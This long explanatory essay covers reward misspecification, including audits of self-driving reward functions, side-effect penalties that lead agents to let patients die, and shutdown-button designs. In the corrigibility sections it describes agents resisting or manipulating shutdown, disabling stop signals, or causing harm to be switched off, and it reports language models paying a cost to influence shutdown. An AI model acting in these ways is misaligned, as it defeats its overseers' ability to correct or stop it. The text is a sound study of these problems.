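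One of them comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car earns 1 point per metre towards its destination and 0.05 points for each km/h it gains in speed. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane completely and 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage. Suppose it reaches 60 km/h on a 1-kilometre route, then swerves out of its lane and crashes at the halfway mark. Its return is

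500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

The parked car's return is 0. The table gives the estimates for all nine, with one correction explained below.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Destination reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
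| Motorway driving (2019) | about 670 | 0 | about 1,360 |
| City driving at a target speed (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving with a motion planner (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Only the last two rank the crash below staying parked. Knox and colleagues calculated no returns for the nine papers they did not study closely, but they suspect a similar proportion would fail.

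Reaching the destination has the highest return in every row, so a program that can drive well gains nothing by crashing. Ranking a crash above staying parked matters when the car is unlikely to arrive, for example in heavy snow or with a failing sensor. Under the CARLA rule, a car that is certain to crash halfway still gets a higher return by setting out than by staying parked.

In most of the seven cases, the car keeps the points it collected before the crash, and the penalty is small by comparison. Under the CIRL rule, a car travelling at 60 km/h gains 600 points per second and loses 100 for hitting a pedestrian, so a sixth of a second of driving offsets the penalty. A second spent overlapping the oncoming lane loses 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

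The reward function with the motion planner has a different fault, termination bias, which also occurs in the grid world. It deducts nearly 17 points for every second the car stands still when its desired speed is 60 km/h. Over the six-minute time limit, these deductions far outweigh the 50-point penalty for a collision, so even an immediate crash scores better than staying parked.

That result, however, depends on the audit's assumption that the desired speed is fixed at 60 km/h. The program sets this speed itself, and if it lowered it almost to zero, the parked car would avoid the deduction and collect points for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Under the audit's other assumptions, its return would be about 2,290, more than four times that of a successful drive. The reward function would still be faulty, but it would rank parking above every other outcome. Knox and colleagues expected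 that different assumptions would not change their qualitative results, but a different desired speed could.

The audit also sums rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers trained with a discount factor below 1. Applying those factors would not correct the order of any of the seven pairs, because discounting shrinks a penalty more the later it comes.

### Indifference points

A reward function can rank the three outcomes correctly and still encourage reckless driving. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with a return of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If the car crashes on 10% of its trips, its average return from driving is

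0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

That is more than 0, so under this reward the car should drive, although few people would ride in a car that crashes on one trip in ten.

The *indifference point* is the probability of success, p, at which a gamble and a safe option have the same value. Here the gamble is to set out and the safe option is to stay parked, so

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

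Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) ÷ (G(success) − G(crash))

In the example, p = 50 ÷ 60 = 5/6, so driving has the higher average return if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert p into kilometres per collision:

(p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route in kilometres

The fraction p ÷ (1 − p) is the number of completed trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash. At p = 5/6, the car completes 5 trips per crash, so on a 1-kilometre route it drives 5.5 kilometres per collision.

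In the junction paper, the car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and gains 1 point for getting across. The indifference point, the probability of crossing without a collision at which driving and staying parked score the same, is about 0.835. Over the crossing's roughly 20 metres, that is one collision every 110 metres. For LeTS-Drive, the indifference point is 0.9617 on a 40-metre route, or one collision every 1.02 kilometres.

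Both versions of the audit print a return of −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but that figure omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Including it gives the −2,342 in the table, which produces the published indifference point.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk teenager crashes. They took police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that drives the fewest kilometres per collision, and multiplied the risk by 37 to allow for a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more. The result is roughly one collision every 2,000 kilometres. All nine reward functions favour driving over staying parked even at that crash rate. LeTS-Drive is the strictest, but it would still favour driving for a car that crashed almost 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. Seven of the nine favour driving even when a crash is certain. One of those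 seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

The comparison is rough because many minor collisions are never reported to the police, and because a car crossing a junction or a crowd faces more danger per metre than one on an open road. Counting trips instead of kilometres avoids the second problem. At the indifference point, the car crashes on one junction crossing in six, or on one LeTS-Drive trip in 26. Both rates are far too high, whatever the correct figure for drunk teenagers is.

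The time limit also affects the result. The junction car had 20 seconds to cross in the version the audit scored, but 60 seconds in versions where something blocked its view. Waiting out the longer limit loses 3 points instead of 1. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, the indifference point falls to 0.65, and driving scores higher than waiting even for a car that crashes on one crossing in three. With a limit of more than 202 seconds, a crash would score higher than waiting, for the same reason the lost robot quit.

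### Why designers keep the crash penalty low

A harsh penalty can teach an inexperienced agent never to move, just as the simulated wolf stopped chasing sheep when the penalty for hitting boulders became too large. Suppose again that success earns 10 points and staying parked earns 0. Driving then scores higher on average than staying parked only if the crash penalty is below 10 × p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the proportion of trips the car currently completes.

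| Trips completed | Largest crash penalty at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 990 |
| 99.95% | about 20,000 |

A beginner that completes one trip in five will stay parked if a crash loses 50 points, so it gets no practice. A penalty of 2 points would keep it driving but is far too low for a car that carries passengers. On a 1-kilometre route, the last row corresponds to the drunk teenager's 2,000 kilometres per collision.

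Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true crash penalty according to the risk the designers would accept in the real world, then starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it as the car improves. The smaller penalties are a temporary form of reward shaping and don't affect which policy is best once the penalty reaches its true value. Another option is to start training with a program that can already drive reasonably well.

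The audit includes no experiment that tests these proposals. The car would go back to staying parked if the penalty rose faster than its skill, or if it still crashed too often when training ended, though in the second case the designers should want it to park. Very large penalties can also lose their effect if the training method caps rewards, as in the Space Invaders experiment.

Designers also need a way to choose the final penalty. Knox and colleagues propose measuring every outcome in money, including those that people do not normally buy or sell. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a completed trip is worth $20 and every crash kills one person and does no other harm. Driving and staying parked would then have the same average value if about one trip in 580,000 ended in a crash. A full calculation would need to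 include injuries, damage and delays, but it would at least start from an explicit judgement about risk.

### The eight checks

The table lists the audit's eight checks, which include comparing a crash with a parked car and finding the indifference point.

| Check | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the reward function include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| 2. Does it rank outcomes differently from people? | 7 of 9 did |
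| 3. Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 did |
| 4. Has the trained program found a loophole? | One mild case |
| 5. Does it leave out something important? | All 10 did |
| 6. Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count given |
| 7. Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 who described their process did |
| 8. Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 were |

The first check is for reward shaping that could change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping is designed to avoid this. For example, one paper's reward penalised lane changes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the papers in the close study used shaping. Only two acknowledged it, and none separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best policy.

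The second check extends to any pair of drives where people agree which is better, and the third to any choice between a gamble and a safe option. The fourth starts from a trained program that behaves oddly. The designer calculates the return of a run that shows the odd behaviour, then changes the run just enough to remove that behaviour and calculates the return again. If the original run has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole. The racing program, for instance, always tried to stay in the middle of the track, which was not the fastest line, because its reward function encouraged this.

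Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes of the CoastRunners kind. They suggest that trial and error had already removed them, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. But trial and error only catches faults that show up in the designer's own tests. If a car learns to reach its destination in the simulator, the designer won't see from its behaviour that the reward function also favours driving over staying parked when a crash is certain.

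The remaining checks are simpler. A reward function that omits passengers' comfort, for example, gives the car no reason to brake gently. One that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts some of the same damage twice. In the 2021 version, failing any of the first four checks is a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning. In the journal version, Knox and colleagues also count leaving out something important as a fault.

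### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that driving rewards are typically a weighted sum of separate rewards and penalties, and warns that too many terms can obscure the main task. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the safety terms in earlier work are too simple for real traffic. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car earns points for distance and speed, loses points for straying from the lane centre, and receives a single penalty if it crashes. Under a reward of this form, crashing scores higher than staying parked whenever the points collected before the crash exceed the penalty.

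Some designers instead give a small reward for every step without a collision, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A parked car collects this reward too, so the reward raises the return for staying parked and can produce survival bias.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), which cites the audit, replaced the long sum with one main reward. The car earns 1 point for each 1% of the route it completes, up to 100. Minor offences such as speeding reduce the points it earns at that moment. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point. A crash halfway therefore has a return of about 50 − 1 = 49, compared with 0 for staying parked, so this reward function also fails the audit's comparison. Only a crash in the first 1% of the route scores worse than staying parked.

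Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that a beginner would not lose points for starting to drive. The main deterrent is losing the points for the rest of the route. A crash halfway forfeits 50 points in addition to the penalty, but a crash with 2% of the route left forfeits only 2. The deterrent is weakest just before the destination, although a collision there does as much harm as anywhere else.

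The program nevertheless learned to drive fairly carefully. On simulated city routes, it scored 0.36 for collisions with vehicles and 0.01 for collisions with pedestrians, where lower is better. An earlier program called Roach scored 2.42 and 0.45. A reward that fails the audit's comparison can therefore still teach a car to avoid crashes when it can usually finish the route. These results do not show whether the car would refuse to drive when it should.

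Jaeger and colleagues show that cars that never move are a real problem. Roach's reward function adds up terms for speed, position and direction. When they retrained a car with this function, using 1,024 steps of experience for each policy update instead of 256, the car stayed still on many routes, because a stationary car in the right place and facing the right way still scores well on two of the three terms. Its driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100, while the score for the simpler reward function rose from 21 to 38. The rewards for position and direction kept the car still, so this result is not evidence that harsh crash penalties keep cars parked.

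With its original settings, Roach sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Its reward function gives points for standing still at a red light, and lights in the simulator are red most of the time. The car could collect points during the next red light by waiting through the green one. CaRL's reward function removes this incentive because a stationary car earns nothing.

The benchmark's driving score can also rank a crash above staying parked. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each offence. A parked car scores 0, and a car that crashes halfway scores more unless the factor has fallen to zero. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately matched their reward function to this score, so ranking parking above crashing would have made the match worse.

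Measuring progress by distance has another weakness, which Knox and colleagues illustrate with two taxi services. One always drops its passengers off halfway, while the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both complete 50% of the route on average, but most commuters would prefer the second.

Other researchers now have AI models write the reward function. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) describes one such system, which scores the resulting driving by the proportion of tasks completed. A crash and a parked car are equally bad by that measure, so it gives the search no basis for choosing a reward function that ranks them correctly.

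Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used AI models to search for reward functions for a racing game. Peter Stone worked on both this system and the audit. A language model proposes reward functions, and a model that can interpret images compares the driving they produce, with some human feedback. The resulting programs raced competitively with GT Sophy, a champion-level driving program. The search automates much of the trial and error warned about in the audit, but it also compares drives, which is how the audit's reversals were found. Such a system could detect the same fault in road-driving rewards if its comparisons included a crash and a parked car.

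## Two safety proposals that can backfire: penalties for side effects and payoffs for shutdown

All ten of the reward functions for driving that Knox and colleagues studied closely left out something important. Designers can add a penalty for each omission they notice, but they will probably miss some. AI safety researchers have therefore proposed more general safeguards for agents whose reward functions may be faulty. One is a penalty for any change to the world beyond what the task requires. Another is a payoff for shutdown, so that the agent has no reason to stop people from switching it off. Each can create a perverse incentive of its own.

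### Penalising change from a baseline

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The designers want the robot to walk round the vase, but they can't list every object it might break. They also can't forbid all permanent changes, because a robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a penalty that the agent weighs against its task reward. At each step it receives

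r − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here r is the task reward, d measures how far the world is from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from making the omelette.

The baseline could be the *starting state*, which is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state it would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step and then done nothing.

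Suppose a hospital robot earns 50 points for curing a patient who would otherwise die in the first minute of a 20-minute episode. It loses 2 points for every minute in which the patient is alive in reality but dead in the baseline, or the reverse. The patient survives on a drip, which the robot can remove in the second minute.

| What the robot does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
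|---|---|---|---|
| Cures the patient and leaves the drip in | 50 | 10 | 48 |
| Cures the patient, then removes the drip | 12 | 48 | 46 |
| Does nothing | −40 | 0 | 0 |

Under the inaction baseline, the robot does best to cure the patient, collect the 50 points and then let the patient die. The patient would have died without the robot, so every minute of survival counts as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *offsetting*. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't eliminate the incentive, because removing the drip avoids 19 minutes of penalties at any positive weight. If the penalty were above 2.5 points a minute, even leaving the patient untreated would score higher than a lasting cure. Changing the task reward could help, because if the robot earned 2.5 points for each minute the patient lived, instead of 50 for the cure, each minute of survival would earn more than it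 lost.

The starting state works well here because the patient was alive at the start, but it fails when other people change things. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, while the robot only has to reach a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the robot incurs a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, without lengthening its route.

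The stepwise baseline gives the right order in both cases. It penalises each change once, when the robot makes it, and ignores changes that would have happened anyway.

### Measuring lost options

The hospital penalty tracks a single fact, whether the patient is alive. For a more general measure, Krakovna and colleagues use the *reachability* of one state from another. This is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if discounting makes distant states count for less. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

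d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Suppose a shelf holds three vases, each whole or broken, which makes eight possible states. While all three are whole, the robot can reach all eight. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so without discounting d is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking a second raises d to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. A simpler measure depends only on whether the robot can return to the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, that measure reaches its maximum of 1 when the first vase breaks, so it gives the robot no reason to spare the others.

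Relative reachability still penalises each additional broken vase less than the one before. On a shelf of 100 vases, breaking the first would add 0.5 to the penalty and breaking the hundredth would add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, which might correct this, but someone would have to supply the weights.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related measure called *attainable utility preservation*. They give the agent a set of additional reward functions and penalise actions that change how much it could earn under them. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return still available under the i-th of these after action a in state s, the agent's reward is

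R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Here λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty, and "nothing" is the action of doing nothing. The additional reward functions can be random. Trapping a crate in a corner reduces the return the robot could get under every function that favours having the crate somewhere else, so even random functions discourage it. In Turner and colleagues' tests, as few as five additional functions were enough.

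### Grid-world results

Krakovna and colleagues scored trained programs from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour. In one world, a program with no side-effect penalty scored 0 because it pushed a box into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good. Programs with a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 under every baseline.

In two other worlds, the penalty caused the harm. In the sushi world, a program scored 0.8 without a penalty. Either penalty, when measured from the starting state, reduced the score to 0 because it led the program to take the customer's dish off the belt. In the other world, a program earned 50 points for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. It scored 0.98 without a penalty, but 0 with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline, because it took the vase off the belt, collected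 the points, and then put the vase back to break.

For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the best, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the zeros. Programs with the stepwise baseline avoided both faults, as did one that combined the inaction baseline with a version of relative reachability that ignores delays and penalises only lost options. The program can always put the vase back on the belt, so rescuing it removes no options and leaves nothing to offset.

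Turner and colleagues found the same pattern. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each of their four test worlds for side effects.

| Attainable utility penalty | Doesn't trap a crate | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inaction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
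| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even with the stepwise baseline, too large a penalty can stop the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing under the additional reward functions. The fraction in the formula is then 1, so reaching the goal earns 1 − λ, or 0.33 at Turner and colleagues' usual setting of λ = 0.67. When λ is above 1, reaching the goal earns a negative reward, while doing nothing incurs no penalty. Their agent never finished at those settings. They suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes effective. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the agent is in use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

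### When doing nothing is dangerous

The stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing is harmless. But a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the car therefore incurs no penalty for spilling its passengers' coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

This problem is worse for the hospital robot if the patient needs a new dose every minute instead of a drip. Each dose loses 2 points because it keeps alive a patient who would die if the robot did nothing. Treating the patient for all 20 minutes returns 50 − 40 = 10, while stopping after the first dose returns 48. The robot therefore has an incentive to let the patient die again, even with the stepwise baseline. A different default, such as continuing the treatment or following the road, would remove this incentive, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that such defaults are hard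 to define for tasks in general.

If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that avoids shutdown has more options than it would have had by doing nothing, so a penalty for lost options alone does not discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore penalise gains in options as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues caution that penalising gains can also hinder changes people want.

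### A payoff for shutdown

An agent usually earns nothing after shutdown, so most reward functions give it a reason to keep running. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for a reward function under which an agent shuts down when people press a button and doesn't try to cause or prevent the press. They doubted that penalties for deception or for blocking the button would be enough, because an agent that still gained by deceiving people would have a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They first considered a fixed payoff for shutting down.

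Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a day's work, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button before it starts. By giving up 1 point of work, the robot can influence them so that the chance falls to 10% or rises to 90%. If shutdown pays P points, its average returns are:

Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × P

Make a press less likely: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × P

Make a press more likely: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × P

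| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Leaving the button alone is best only if the payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25. If influencing the programmers used up only 0.1 points of work, the range would shrink to between 9.78 and 10.03. The easier it is for the agent to influence people, the more exact the payoff has to be.

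Soares and colleagues warn that too high a payoff for shutdown could be very dangerous. Stopping is then worth more to the robot than carrying on, as under the quitting rule in the grid world, but this robot may not be able to reach its own button. If it can't, it could do best by causing harm until the programmers press the button. This is the severe form of preference reversal, because the agent gets its highest payoff from the behaviour the button was meant to stop.

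In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) nevertheless defend building AI systems whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system found a way to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people, which would warn the designers about its abilities. They accept that it could have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argue that this problem is not so serious. Their argument is most convincing for a system that can press its own off-button.

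### Utility indifference

A shutdown payoff of 10 points can match the value of the robot's work in the morning but be too low by noon, if a large order raises the value of the day's work from 10 points to 15. A method called utility indifference adjusts the payoff to match. Armstrong (2010) introduced it in *Utility indifference* with the example of an AI system and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of defection. The system would normally have a reason to seize the detonator, but not if it were indifferent to the explosion.

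Soares and colleagues analysed a variation on this method. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives its normal return. If someone does, it receives a score for how well it shuts down, plus a correction:

f = (average normal return if nobody presses) − (average shutdown score if somebody does)

The agent calculates both averages for the action it is considering. Suppose the warehouse robot's shutdown score is 3. If it leaves the button alone, f = 10 − 3 = 7, and it expects 10 points with or without a press. If it gives up a point to influence the programmers, f = 9 − 3 = 6, and it expects 9 either way. It therefore gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, and won't give up any work to do so.

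But the correction gives the agent an incentive to have the button pressed after bad news. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its average return is 5. It can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average normal return without a press is 10. Because the correction gives the agent the same 10 points after tails, it builds the arm.

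Longer odds make the distortion larger. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 points is worth 0.01 points on average. If an arm presses the button after every losing ticket, the agent values the ticket at 10 points, although it will almost certainly be switched off. An agent that could not reach the button might commit itself to behaving destructively after bad news, so that people would press it. Utility indifference can therefore restore the incentive to cause harm that it was supposed to remove.

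The correction, f, also compensates the agent for damage to the shutdown mechanism. Suppose an agent is writing control software for building machinery, and making the machines obey a stop signal reduces its normal return from 10 to 9.9. Shutdown scores 3 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep running. With software that obeys the signal, f is 6.9 and the agent expects 9.9 points. With software that ignores it, f is 1,010 and the agent expects 10. The agent therefore chooses the software that ignores the signal, however bad the result of a shutdown would be. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article, lists preserving the switch among the aims of this research, so the variation fails by that standard.

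Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might remove the incentive to manage the news. They considered the second flaw harder to fix, because compensating the agent is central to the method. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids that flaw but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and accept bad gambles. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later proved that another design has the desired shutdown behaviour in a broad range of simplified worlds that satisfy a condition on how the agent can preserve its reward function.

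### No preference between runs of different length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents with *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). Such an agent can prefer one run to another only if both last equally long. For example, it prefers 4 coins in two minutes to 3 coins in two minutes, but has no preference between either of these and 10 coins in five minutes.

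This lack of preference is different from indifference. If an agent were indifferent between 3 coins in two minutes and 10 coins in five, raising the 3 to 4 would make it prefer the shorter run. A POST agent still has no preference after the change, so designers don't have to find a payoff that exactly balances the two runs.

Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent maximise its expected return while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 4 points on a short day and 10 on a full day, and weights both lengths equally. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7 points, whatever the chance of an early shutdown. If the robot gave up a point of work on both short and full days to make a full day more likely, the value would fall to 6, so it has no reason to do this.

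In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) used a reward function called DReST to train such agents. DReST reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same run length. In a simplified version, an agent plays two runs, and its reward for each is the proportion of available coins it collects. If both runs have the same length, the reward for the second shrinks by a tenth.

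An agent that always collects every coin and chooses the same length earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. It could earn 2 by alternating lengths, but training prevents it from knowing which run it is in. Its best option is to choose a length at random, which earns 1.95 on average. It still has a reason to collect every coin available within the chosen length. In the 2024 experiments, simple grid-world agents learned both to choose lengths at random and to collect coins effectively.

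In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They define an agent's usefulness as its average score relative to the best possible score for a run of the same length. The neural-network agents were 11% or 18% more useful than agents with a more conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm.

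They also gave the language models a new kind of choice, in which a model could incur a cost to influence when shutdown occurred. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these changes:

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where this was the most likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62, falling to 0.30 | 59%, falling to 1% |
| Llama | 0.42, falling to 0.23 | 53%, falling to 0% |

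The training had an effect outside the situations it covered, which is encouraging. However, a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to change the length of its run. The models would still do so in roughly a quarter of cases if they chose at random according to these probabilities, but almost never if they always took their most likely option.

### What neutrality gives up

Long runs are often better for the people an agent works for. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that POST imposes a "safety tax" because the agent gives up the benefits of running for longer. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. A conventional agent chooses the long run, while a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. Both get perfect usefulness scores, because the score compares each agent only with the best it could do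 in a run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

How much this matters depends on who controls how long the agent runs. If people decide when to stop it, they lose little from its neutrality. If the agent has to act to keep running, such as by recharging its battery, neutrality gives it no reason to do so. Neutrality also doesn't guarantee that any new programs the agent writes will be neutral, although the agent would have no reason to sacrifice anything to hide them.

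Thorstad also questions whether designers need to accept this loss. Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcomes it expects without shutdown will reliably try to prevent shutdown, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, only what happens afterwards. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could do serious harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may comply. He compares this to his dog, which drops something disgusting when told to, even though it would rather eat it.

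Soares and colleagues had described a case in which that evidence would not help. Suppose programmers build an agent that is uncertain about what satisfies people, and give it the goal of maximising their inner satisfaction. They expect to correct it by showing alarm. The agent might instead investigate which drugs produce the most satisfaction, and resist shutdown so that it can keep drugging people. Thorstad thinks an agent that sometimes disobeys is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Whether POST's drawbacks are worth accepting depends largely on how likely an agent is to go that far, because a shutdown button matters most when the designers have got the agent's goals wrong.

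## Language models penalised for length, extra steps or wrong answers

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, training them on questions whose answers a program can check. For example, the model writes several attempts at a mathematics problem, and each earns 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that scored well. Each attempt is an episode, and each step adds one *token*, a word or part of a word.

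*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) points out that a correct answer scores the same under this reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Models often write thousands of tokens on problems that need far fewer, and every token uses computing time, so many developers subtract a small penalty for length. Models that use tools, for example to run commands or phone a company, may also lose points for extra or forbidden actions.

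### When a quick guess beats a full attempt

Suppose a model solves a hard problem 30% of the time if it reasons for 8,000 tokens, and 5% of the time if it guesses after 200. The table gives the average return of each policy under three rules.

| Policy | No penalty | 0.00004 points per token | Same penalty, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attempt | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02 | 0.30 × (1 − 0.32) = 0.20 |
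| Quick guess | 0.05 | 0.05 − 0.008 = 0.042 | 0.05 × (1 − 0.008) = 0.05 |

With the penalty on every token, the model scores higher by giving up and guessing. As in the grid world, the two policies tie when the penalty equals the expected reward lost by guessing divided by the number of tokens saved, which is 0.25 ÷ 7,800, or about 0.000032 per token. If the full attempt succeeded 95% of the time, it would return 0.63 and easily beat the guess. A uniform penalty therefore encourages giving up mainly on hard problems.

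Lee and colleagues tested a penalty of almost this size. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 1,200 rounds and subtracted about 0.000037 points per token. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the average answer shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561, and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 68.0%. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 harder problems, accuracy fell from 30% to zero.

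This happens only partly because the model learns that guessing scores better. The next table applies the penalty to the published accuracies and lengths.

| Average return | Before training | After 400 rounds | After 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| OlympiadBench (harder) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| AIME 2025 (hardest) | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.07 |

Giving up raised the return on AIME, as expected from the arithmetic, but on MATH-500 the model ended with a lower return than it had at round 400, so it was no longer improving even by its own reward. These figures are rough, because the model trained on different problems and could write longer answers in the tests than in training. But they suggest that the learning method made the collapse worse than the penalty alone would have.

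### Scores relative to a group

The method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is widely used for training reasoning models. It compares several attempts at the same problem and gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has two attempts, both wrong, one 2,000 tokens long and the other 4,000. With a penalty of 0.00004 points per token, their rewards are −0.08 and −0.16. The average is −0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the shorter attempt has an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1.

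A pair of one right and one wrong answer would have received the same advantages. The two wrong answers would also have received them if the penalty were a hundred times smaller, because the division cancels the penalty's size. So when every attempt at a problem fails, training pushes the model towards shorter answers as strongly as it pushes it towards correct ones on other problems.

Lee and colleagues go further and argue that these advantages can grow without limit as the lengths in a group become more alike. This is wrong because in a group of 16, the size they used, the formula can't give an advantage above about 3.9. But the amplification is real and fits their results. All eight methods that varied the reward continuously with the length of wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the other six.

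A more detailed comparison in the same paper is less convincing. Correct answers earned a bonus for brevity, and the weight of the length penalty on wrong answers varied between runs. All three runs with a penalty collapsed, even at the lowest weight, but so did one of the two runs without a penalty. The printed formula also deducts more for short wrong answers than for long ones, which is the reverse of what the paper's explanation assumes.

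### Penalising only correct answers

The most common remedy is to apply the length penalty only to correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a correct answer of length l earns 1 − γl and a wrong one earns 0 (γ here is the penalty per token, not the discount factor). In the example above, the full attempt now returns 0.20 and the guess 0.05. Guessing becomes the better policy only when the penalty exceeds about 0.0001 per token, three times the earlier threshold. When every attempt fails, all the rewards are 0, so they don't favour any attempt over another.

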